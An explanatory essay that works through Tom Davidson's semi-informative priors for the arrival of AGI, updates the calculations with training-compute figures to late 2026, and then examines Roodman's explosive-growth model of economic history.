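A first-trial probability of 1/300 is easier to judge as a date. The formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first *g* − 1 trials, so someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI even odds of arriving by 2255.

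We can update the calculation by counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures. Then *n* is 70 and *m* is 74, and the chance of AGI by 2100 is 74/443, or about 17%. The denominator is unchanged because *n* + *m* is still 144, the number of years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2100. Each further year of failure lowers the chance by 1/443, less than a quarter of a percentage point. Between 2020 and 2026, a person in isolation who learned only that AGI had still not arrived would barely change their estimate of the chance of AGI this century.

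The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the model's forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would give a 48% chance of AGI by 2100.

### Where does 1/300 come from?

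Of the four inputs, the first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that may resemble the effort to build AGI. He chose them because he could get a meaningful number from each, not because he thought they were the most relevant, and he calls all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
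|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies with a large impact that such fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
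| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson relies most on the record of serious scientific fields. He lists 11 cases in which such a field achieved an ambitious goal, and the median time was 75 years. Since every case on the list succeeded, he allows for selection bias. His optimistic estimate gives a 50% chance of AGI within 50 years of effort, and his conservative estimate gives a 25% chance within 100 years.

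Half the successes on the list took 75 years or less, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives only a 20% chance of success in 75 years. That makes the right allowance for failures if, for every two projects that succeeded, three equally ambitious ones never did. The true ratio could easily be higher or lower. Davidson suggests, as future work, collecting the central aims of many scientific fields and finding out how often the fields achieve them. Until someone does this, his most informative class gives us reason not to assign AGI a tiny chance, but little reason to prefer 1/300 to 1/150 or 1/600.

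AGI also has to qualify for this class. Davidson's supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts expect it to be possible eventually and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a number of decades. The second condition relies on expert opinion about timing, which Davidson says he leaves out of the prior. The inconsistency is small, because the condition decides only whether AGI belongs in the class. But someone who later raises their estimate because AI researchers expect AGI within decades has already used a little of that evidence.

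We can check the method against other technologies that people were pursuing in 2020. If we give AGI a fair chance because a serious field wants to build it, we should do the same for other technologies in that position. Davidson supposes that there were ten potentially transformative ones. If each had gone 64 years without success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would give each a 5.8% chance in the following decade, or about 0.6 expected successes in total. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, so 1/100 is about as high as he can go. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the limit would be about 1/300. He thinks the check is highly relevant in principle, since nobody should trust a method that keeps predicting inventions that don't arrive. But he finds it hard to carry out cleanly and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

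The limit of 1/130 comes from the history of transformative technologies. AGI is one of several possible transformative technologies, so the chance that it arrives in a given year cannot exceed the chance that at least one of them does. Davidson assumes that there have been two such developments in 10,000 years, and that the chance of one in a given year is proportional to the technological progress made that year. Progress is much faster now than it was in the Bronze Age, so his estimate for a year now is much higher than the average of 1 in 5,000.

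The limit depends heavily on that assumption. A first-trial probability of 1/130 allows up to a 29% chance of AGI by 2100, while 1/5,000 allows only 1.6%. Weighting years by progress seems better than treating them all alike, since a society that invents almost nothing is unlikely to invent something transformative. But two cases cannot show that the chance is strictly proportional to progress, and Davidson says there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. *The next technological revolution could come this century*, a short note based on the dates of the rise of *Homo sapiens*, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution, finds that the historical record is consistent with another revolution before 2100. This is evidence against the view that history rules one out, but so few dates are also consistent with many other forecasts.

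The mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures remained open, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Used alone, that rate would imply a 26% chance of AGI by 2100. But Davidson considers the conjectures the least relevant comparison, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

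This reference class became harder to use in 2026, when AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics. The rate at which mathematicians used to solve such problems is therefore no longer a good guide to the next year. But a rate that included the new proofs would bring evidence of what AI can do into a prior that is supposed to exclude it, and anyone who later cited the same proofs as a sign that AGI was near would be counting them twice. The older rate avoids this problem because it describes how long hard intellectual work took when people did it without AI.

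Davidson doesn't use a formula to combine the four classes. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and picks 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to defend. He chose a lower rate than the one for conjectures partly because he thinks AGI requires unusually many separate achievements. He also says someone else could reasonably draw figures from the classes that differ from his by a factor of three. If 1/300 were three times lower or higher, the chance of AGI by 2100 would be 8% or 33%.

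The method is also too imprecise to distinguish between similar goals. Davidson concedes that someone forecasting a slightly easier or harder kind of AI might make the same rough judgements and reach the same 1/300. This limitation matters, especially for anyone who wants to apply his figure to transformative AI, because small differences in wording moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades.

### Why the failures matter so little

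Davidson's model lets us separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the starting assumption. The last column of the table gives the chance of AGI by 2100 if research had begun in 2021, with no earlier failures to consider.

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2100 without the 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% | 55% | 99% |
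| 1/50 | 43% | 12% | 41% | 62% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% | 33% | 45% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% | 18% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1.5% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| 1/3,000 | 98% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

For someone who starts at 1/1,000, the failures lower the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 7.4% to 7.0%. This person would be almost as doubtful without the failures, even though they might cite them as the reason for their doubts. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller had expected rain every other day, the estimated chance of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If the traveller had expected rain one day in fifty, it falls only from 1/50 to 1/60, because ten dry days in a row were already likely.

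The failures are also weak evidence about which starting assumption is right. Someone who started at 1/1,000 would have given a 94% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, and someone who started at 1/100 would have given a 61% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5 in favour of the more sceptical view. If we had started with equal confidence in the two, we would now have 61% confidence in 1/1,000 and 39% in 1/100.

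The failures count far more against optimists. Davidson notes that however easy someone thought AGI would be, 64 failures limit the chance of it by 2036 to 20%. The same reasoning limits the chance by 2100 to 56%. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who derives near-certainty from general considerations, but it doesn't support starting near zero.

A very low prior therefore has to come from the first-trial probability. In this model, someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving between the end of 2026 and 2100 must think that a sensible person in 1956 would have expected the work to take about 7,000 years, which is longer than recorded history. With a 0.1% chance, the expected time rises to about 74,000 years. There could be a good argument for such a view, but it would have to rest on something other than 70 years of failed attempts.

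The reply to the sceptic leaves open whether 1/300 is right. The disagreement is now about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, and the reference classes provide only weak evidence about that.

### Counting from an earlier date

A sceptic could argue that the record of failure is longer. Philosophers were trying to describe rational thought as a system of symbols by about 1650, and people have always looked for ways to avoid work. If we count every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives only a 0.22% chance of AGI by 2036 and about a 1% chance by 2100.

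Davidson objects that this treats a year in ancient Egypt as if it offered the same opportunity to build AGI as a year in the age of computers. He weights earlier years by world population, economic growth, or technological progress, using growth in income per person in France as a proxy for the last. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, depending on the measure. With these extra years of failure, the chance of AGI is about 3% by 2036 and 12–14% by 2100.

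With one virtual success, an earlier start has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. Davidson explains that adding 139 failures to a first-trial probability of 1/100 is equivalent to starting in 1956 at 1/239. The long history of failure is therefore not a separate objection if the first-trial probability already reflects how little success people had before computers.

A later start raises the chance of success, but this effect is also modest when the first-trial probability is low. Davidson considers starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% and by 2100 from 18% to 20%. Choosing that date relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, although Davidson says he excludes comparisons between AI and the brain.

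### What if AGI is impossible?

In the basic model, AGI always arrives if people keep trying for long enough. Davidson therefore allows some probability that it never will. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and the probability that AGI never arrives was 20% in 1956, the failures through the end of 2020 raise the latter to 23%. Allowing for this possibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%, and by 2100 from 18% to 14%.

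The effect is larger for optimists. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 10 chance each year at the start, and a 20% chance of being impossible, should by 2020 have been 67% confident that it was impossible. They should then have given AGI a 5.9% chance of arriving by 2036, lower than the 7.9% for someone who started at 1 in 50. Failure at a task that looked easy gives us more reason to suspect that it cannot be done.

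To bring the chance by 2100 down to 1% in this way while keeping 1/300, someone in 1956 would have needed to be about 93% sure that AGI was impossible. Davidson thinks the probability that AGI is impossible should be fairly small, because most experts consider it feasible in principle and humans show that general intelligence can exist. The human example is strong evidence against a law of nature that forbids general intelligence, but weaker evidence that people can reproduce it in software for no more than the cost of human labour, as his definition of AGI requires.

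### Models with several steps

In the basic model, AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year of research. This is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were. Researchers probably had to solve several problems first, and could not start on some until they had solved others.

Davidson tests this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. He keeps the overall chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, as in the basic model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If there are two achievements, each needs about a 50% chance of success within 100 years, because 50% of 50% is 25%. That corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/100 for each. With ten achievements, the first-trial probability for each is about 1/17.

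The extra requirements raise the forecast. With two achievements, the chance of AGI is 5.4% by 2036 instead of 4.2%, and 23% by 2100 instead of 18%. With 100 achievements, the chance by 2036 is 6.9%. Having to finish everything makes success very unlikely in the early decades. Because Davidson has fixed the total chance of success for the first century, more of it must fall in the later decades, which are still to come. Requiring researchers to complete the steps in order has a similar but stronger effect.

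These results depend on two of Davidson's choices. He holds the 100-year chance fixed because, he says, he already allowed for the difficulty of combining many achievements when he chose 1/300. Someone who had not allowed for this difficulty should lower the 100-year chance first. He also assumes we know only that some achievements remain, not how many.

Knowing more about what remains could change the forecast a lot. Suppose that three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of work on each, and that Laplace's optimistic rule applies to all three. Davidson finds that the chance of AGI by 2036 then drops from 20% to 0.8%. The effect is smaller over a longer period, and the same assumptions give 17% by 2100. He also notes that independence is a strong assumption. Even if researchers had already solved 997 out of 1,000 problems, those successes would not change the model's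 estimate for the last three.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a method that Davidson avoids. They listed steps they considered necessary for AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities. This required judging what still stood in the way of such AI, so their result belongs with the evidence about AI and is not a rival estimate of the prior. Their forecast also stops at 2043, well before 2100.

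### Near dates and distant ones

Economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions upfront with papers that make readers search for them. In Davidson's work, readers could easily miss the assumption that every trial has the same underlying chance of success. This assumption weakens near-term forecasts the most, because they depend most on the current state of the technology.

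Davidson considers his near-term figures too high and corrects them by assuming that AGI does not arrive in the first few years of the forecast. Assuming that it does not arrive by 2025 lowers his combined central estimate for 2036, which also uses growth in research and computing power, from 8% to 4.6%. That is a large correction to the main forecast in his report, which focuses on 2036 so that readers can compare it with Karnofsky's 2016 forecast.

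Such a correction changes the forecast for this century much less than the forecast for 2036. If we count only calendar years and rule out AGI before the end of 2025, the chance by 2036 falls by about a third, from 4.2% to 2.9%, while the chance by 2100 falls only from 18% to 17%. The assumption of a constant chance matters over longer periods too, but Davidson argues that any reasonable alternative that agrees with his model about the first 100 years would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, but the models with several steps support it, since they change the shape of the forecast considerably and its size only moderately.

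### The philosopher's stone

If AGI still has a respectable chance after 64 years of failure, the same reasoning might seem to imply that finding the philosopher's stone or the arrival of the Messiah does too. A method that justified belief in anything people had long hoped for would be worthless.

Davidson answers that such cases call for different inputs. No serious scientific field now aims to find the philosopher's stone, so its first-trial probability should be far lower than AGI's. People looked for it for centuries, so there are more failures to count. It is also much more likely to be impossible, and hardly anyone is still looking for it, whereas work on AI has been growing quickly. For other unlikely events, such as the settlement of Mars, clear signs would appear long in advance, so the absence of those signs rules out success in the near future.

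This answers the objection as it applies to us, but the method looks worse if we imagine someone using it in 1650. Alchemy then attracted some of Europe's ablest investigators, soon including Robert Boyle, and many of them believed they could make the philosopher's stone. A contemporary who trusted them could have considered the stone an ambitious but feasible goal of a serious field. Starting at 1/300, that person would have used the method to arrive at a 25% chance of success within a century.

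One such mistake does not refute the method, since three in four things with a 25% chance should fail to happen. But it shows that the method depends on judging correctly that a goal is feasible and that the field pursuing it is serious. The human brain supports that judgement for AGI because it is a working example of general intelligence, whereas alchemists had no example of a philosopher's stone.

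A fairer test would apply the method to many goals. Davidson proposes collecting what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have assigned sensible probabilities. If about a quarter of the goals it gave a 25% chance had succeeded, 1/300 would be much better supported than it can be by a list of 11 successes.

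## Does the rapid growth of research and computing raise the estimate?

Counting one failure per calendar year gives a year in the 1970s, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as a year in which companies spend billions of dollars on it. If effort brings success closer, a year with more effort should count as more trials. Davidson's isolated person receives yearly figures for researchers and computing power, so Davidson builds two more versions of his rule that use them. One counts each 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as a trial, and the other counts each 1% rise in the most computing power anyone has yet used to develop a single AI system.

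His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% using calendar years to 8% using researchers and 15% using computing power.

### Why a trial is a percentage

The idea comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\varphi}$$

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. Jones argued that φ must be below 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. With a φ of 1 or more, progress would have sped up.

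If *R* is the total research done so far, the model implies that

$$A \propto R^{1/(1-\varphi)}$$

With a φ of −1, for example, researchers must do four times as much work in total to double the level of technology. Each 1% rise in total research raises technology by about 0.5%, but achieving that 1% rise takes more work as research accumulates. It takes 10 researcher-years in a field that has already had 1,000, and 1,000 in a field that has had 100,000.

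Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He admits this is a substantial assumption, since one could give equal chances to equal absolute steps instead. Using percentages makes sense if you don't know whether AGI needs ten times as much research as people have done so far or ten thousand times as much.

### Researchers

When total research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, so the researcher rule differs from the calendar rule only in how many trials a year contains. To use it, Davidson has to choose the growth rate at which the two rules would match. He chooses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over twenty years.

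At 11% growth, a year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure to 2020 therefore count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With the same first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives

$$\frac{40}{300+159+40-1} \approx 8\%$$

Rapid growth in research and computing adds future trials, which raises the estimate, but it also adds past failures, which lowers it. If the past still counted as only 64 failures, the estimate would be 10%.

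The 8% is less secure than the calendar figure because the two growth rates behind it are uncertain. None of Davidson's sources directly reported how fast the number of AI researchers was growing. The rates they suggest range from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the estimate between 3.2% and 11%. If ordinary research fields grow at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, AI's growth looks less unusual and the estimate falls to 5.1%.

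### Computing power

To include computing power, Davidson has to estimate how much growth in computing is equivalent to a given growth in research. He bases this on an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, during a period when total AI research roughly doubled. His central assumption is that five doublings of computing power have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of research. This gives a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,300 for a 1% rise in computing power.

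He starts the count with the computing that one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by eleven factors of ten, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3, which took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Together these make 17.7 tenfold rises. The number of 1% rises in a tenfold rise is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.01} \approx 231$$

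so there had been about 4,090 failures.

Davidson's cautious forecast for 2036 was a $100 million training run and a hundredfold fall in the price of computing. That is about 2,200 times GPT-3's computing power, or 3.3 tenfold rises, and adds about 770 trials:

$$\frac{770}{6{,}300+4{,}090+770-1} \approx 7\%$$

His ambitious forecast, which assumes a $100 billion run and the same fall in price, gives 13%. He weights the cautious forecast slightly more and arrives at about 10%.

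### Brains and evolution

The remaining increase, from 10% to 15%, comes from using biology to estimate how much computing AGI might need. Davidson considers three hypotheses, using estimates by two colleagues, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Under one, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Under another, it has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a run uses as much as all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The third rules out AGI until developers can run a system with as much computing power as a brain for two weeks while they correct its faults, which takes about 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

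The last of these removes most of the past failures from the count. If AGI was out of reach below 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the failures before that point are not evidence of how hard it is, and only about 570 of the 4,090 failures still count. Combined with the evolution estimate, this gives 13% by 2036 on the cautious forecast and 22% on the ambitious one. The childhood estimate, which keeps the 1956 start, gives 8.9% and 16%. Davidson averages these with his earlier results and with a fourth version, which also starts late, to reach 15%.

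He says he doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses and concedes that using them "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report", which was supposed to avoid judging what AGI requires. He defends including them because they give broadly similar answers to his other methods, which he says makes the findings more robust. But they raise the central computing estimate by half, mainly because they introduce the late start. For a reader who wants a prior free of brain comparisons, 10% is therefore the better estimate.

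### The combined estimate

Davidson gives each of the three definitions of a trial an initial weight, reserves some weight for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, and then adjusts the weights to account for the failures up to 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the count | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
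| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in total research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the four weights on the definitions and on impossibility by intuition and encourages readers to enter their own. The low and high columns are more extreme than they may look, because each combines several independent choices in the same direction.

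Allowing for growth roughly doubles the estimate for 2036, to 8%, but raises the estimate for 2100 only to 20%, from 18% with calendar years alone. One reason is the 10% reserved for impossibility. Another is that the versions with many trials also predicted earlier success, so the failures reduced their weight more. Growth this fast also cannot last, since total research growing at 11% a year from 2020 to 2100 would multiply more than 4,000 times. Davidson describes his forecasts of research and computing after 2036 as crude, so the estimate for 2100 is less firmly based than the one for 2036.

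### The forecasts and the record

Computing power has grown much faster than the cautious forecast predicted. Our World in Data, using estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the largest known training run. It used about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 3,100 times as many as GPT-3. That increase equals 3.5 tenfold rises and adds about 810 trials.

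| Davidson's forecast for 2036 | Trials expected from 2020 to 2036 | Share completed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: $100 million run | 770 | 105% |
| Central: $1 billion run | 1,000 | 81% |
| Ambitious: $100 billion run | 1,470 | 55% |

Training compute therefore reached the level in the cautious forecast ten years early. It had nearly reached that level in 2025, when the company xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

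The forecast underestimated both spending on training runs and the growth in computing per dollar. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023. The predicted hundredfold fall in price over 16 years means that a dollar buys about 33% more computing each year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports gains of 49% a year since 2023. Cotra and a later model by Davidson also underestimated the growth of effective computing power, according to a 2025 review by John Crox described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

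Developers often don't publish their training figures, so the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction, depending on the evidence, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were ten times too high, three quarters of the cautious forecast's trials would still have happened. The true record could also be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

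The growth of research is harder to check, partly because a researcher-year no longer represents the same amount of work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Counting only people would leave out that help, but counting the agents as researchers would require judging how good they are, and Davidson wanted to keep that judgement out of the prior.

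### The estimate at the end of 2026

Recomputing the estimate assumes that nobody has yet built AGI. Some dispute this, and Martindale (2026) reports OpenAI's claims for one model in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. But *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, reports that in November 2026 neither that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met Epoch's standard for an employee on samples of Epoch's own work. Davidson's definition of AGI is more demanding than that standard because it covers virtually every cognitive task.

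On this assumption, the number of failed computing trials rises from about 4,090 to 4,900, and the chance that the next 1% rise produces AGI falls from about 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 11,200. The reduction is small because the rule had given only a 7% chance of success in those 810 trials. However, that 7% was the cautious 2021 forecast's entire chance of AGI by 2036, and all the trials behind it have already failed.

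The number of trials each year has changed much more. The cautious forecast implied 48 a year. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That rate would mean 162 trials in 2027 and a 1.4% chance of AGI that year, compared with about 0.5% for 2021 under the cautious forecast. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 of these chips online. Using four times as many chips for the same length of time would add 139 trials, almost three years' worth at the cautious forecast's rate.

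The estimate for 2036 therefore depends mostly on how long the growth lasts. The table below starts from GPT-6 Astra and covers the ten years to the end of 2036. The third column uses the first-trial probability of 1 in 6,300, and the last uses the evolution estimate with its late start.

| Growth of the largest training run | Further trials | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036, evolution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
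| Spending stays level and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year | 400 | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| It reaches the level of Davidson's ambitious forecast | 660 | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 920 | 7.6% | 13% |
| Fivefold a year | 1,620 | 13% | 21% |

The last row is close to an upper limit. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra the record grew about 3.6-fold a year, more slowly than the trend for leading language models. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and after ten more years at that rate a single run would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Other obstacles are nearer. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI points out that once they have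 most of it, they can grow only about as fast as the total supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the third row is a more plausible ceiling than the fourth.

We can calculate a combined estimate by keeping Davidson's central weights, counting everything from 1956 and assuming that research has kept growing at 11% a year. Without the evolution estimate, this gives a 3% to 5% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on the row. Davidson's own 8% fell to 4.6% once he assumed no AGI by 2025, so the unexpectedly fast growth in computing has made little difference to the total. The faster growth raised the estimate by roughly as much as the early, failed computing trials lowered it.

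We can also work out a new figure for 2100 from that fall. It implies that his mixture gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving by 2025. Removing that chance from his 20% leaves

$$\frac{20-3.6}{100-3.6} \approx 17\%$$

Recent growth gives little reason to raise the estimate. If computing power eventually reaches the same ceiling, early growth doesn't add to the total probability for the century. Without the evolution estimate, the computing rule gives a 20% chance between now and 2100 only if the largest training run grows another trillionfold.

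### Is computing power a general reason?

The yearly message to the isolated person includes the amount of computing power used, so the estimate can use that figure. The objection is to assuming that computing power drives progress. Davidson includes it because people have claimed that larger training runs are a key driver of progress in AI, a conclusion they drew from watching AI systems improve. The exchange rate of five doublings comes from an image-recognition test. Someone who later cites the success of larger models as evidence for AGI would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

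One could answer that AI has to run on computers, so anyone in 1956 would have expected faster ones to help. This is a good reason to count computing power in general, but a weaker reason to count the largest single training run, since many early AI programs were not trained at all. Davidson would have preferred to count the total computing power used in AI research, but found it harder to measure and forecast.

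Spending on computing can rise while the largest training run does not grow, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although its spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion in a year. GPT-5 does not count as a trial because it did not set a record for the computing used in training.

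A reader who accepts the objection can give computing power zero weight, as Davidson does in his low estimate. Averaging only his calendar and researcher figures gives about 6% by 2036 instead of 8%. Leaving out computing power matters less for the estimate for this century, because calendar years alone give 17% by 2100, even after accounting for the failures up to 2026.

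## Does economic history make a transformation this century likely?

Records of economic growth go back much further than AI research does, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. Sceptics point to steady growth in the most advanced economies. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption. World output grows by only about 3% a year, even with a rising population and poorer countries catching up. Explosive growth would be ten times as fast, doubling the world economy in less than three years instead of 23, and nothing in its history comes close to that.

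Experts on growth seem to agree with the sceptics. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson notes that the survey provided growth rates for the twentieth century but none for earlier ones, and included no questions about extreme outcomes. A low average also doesn't rule out explosive growth late in the century. Growth of 2% a year until 2095, followed by five years at 30%, averages less than 4%.

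### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. In the data Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, and a third would bring growth to 30% a year.

The second increase in the growth rate took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had been quicker by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Continuing the pattern therefore gives a date that has already passed, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the next increase is close. To say more, we need to know why growth accelerated.

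The usual explanation is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and where most people live close to subsistence, higher output feeds more people. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. Twice as many farmers on twice as many farms produce twice as much food, but if they all also learn a method that doubles yields, they produce four times as much.

The economist Michael Kremer published a model of this loop in 1993, and we can build a simple version from Jones's research equation, *dA*/*dt* = δ*LA*<sup>φ</sup>. *A* is still the level of technology, but *L* is now the whole population, since anyone may have an idea. Suppose that output is *AL*<sup>2/3</sup>, because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Suppose also that births keep everyone at subsistence, so that output per person, *AL*<sup>−1/3</sup>,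 never changes. Population must then grow as the cube of technology, which gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{3+\varphi}$$

Even if φ is −1, so that new ideas become much harder to find, the percentage growth rate of technology doubles whenever technology doubles, because the extra people more than make up for the difficulty.

Total output, *Y*, then follows an equation of the form

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{1+B}$$

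where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, this is ordinary exponential growth at a fixed percentage. If *B* is above 0, the percentage growth rate, *sY<sup>B</sup>*, rises as the economy gets larger. Starting from an output of *Y*<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

$$Y(t) = \left[sB(t_c - t)\right]^{-1/B}, \qquad t_c = \frac{1}{sB\,Y_0^{B}}$$

and output becomes infinite at time *t<sub>c</sub>*.

It may seem odd that anything could become infinite on a particular date, but the reason is simple. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If the first takes 20 years, the time needed for all of them is

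$$20 + 13.7 + 9.3 + \cdots = \frac{20}{1-0.683} \approx 63 \text{ years}$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation like this to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by about half by 2020.

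### Roodman's projection

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion a year, or four million people living on $400 each, to 2019, when he puts it at $73.6 trillion. He adds random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention changes the whole later course of growth, and fits the model's constants to the record. His estimate of *B* is 0.55.

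Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of only 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> that output never becomes infinite, though he had hoped the shocks would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. The median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range from 2031 to 2063. Explosive growth would begin a little earlier. According to Davidson, the model's median for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

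The technical paper behind the post, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports how the date changes with the data:

| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by almost two thirds | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 2043 |
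| Series starting in 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| Series starting in 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| Another historian's series, stopped in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

Large errors in the oldest figures change the date when the projection reaches infinity by only a few years, but recent figures matter much more. With data up to 2000, that date was 31 years away. Nineteen years later, it was still 28 years away. The projection is a poor guide to timing because 19 years of new data made the projected date 16 years later.

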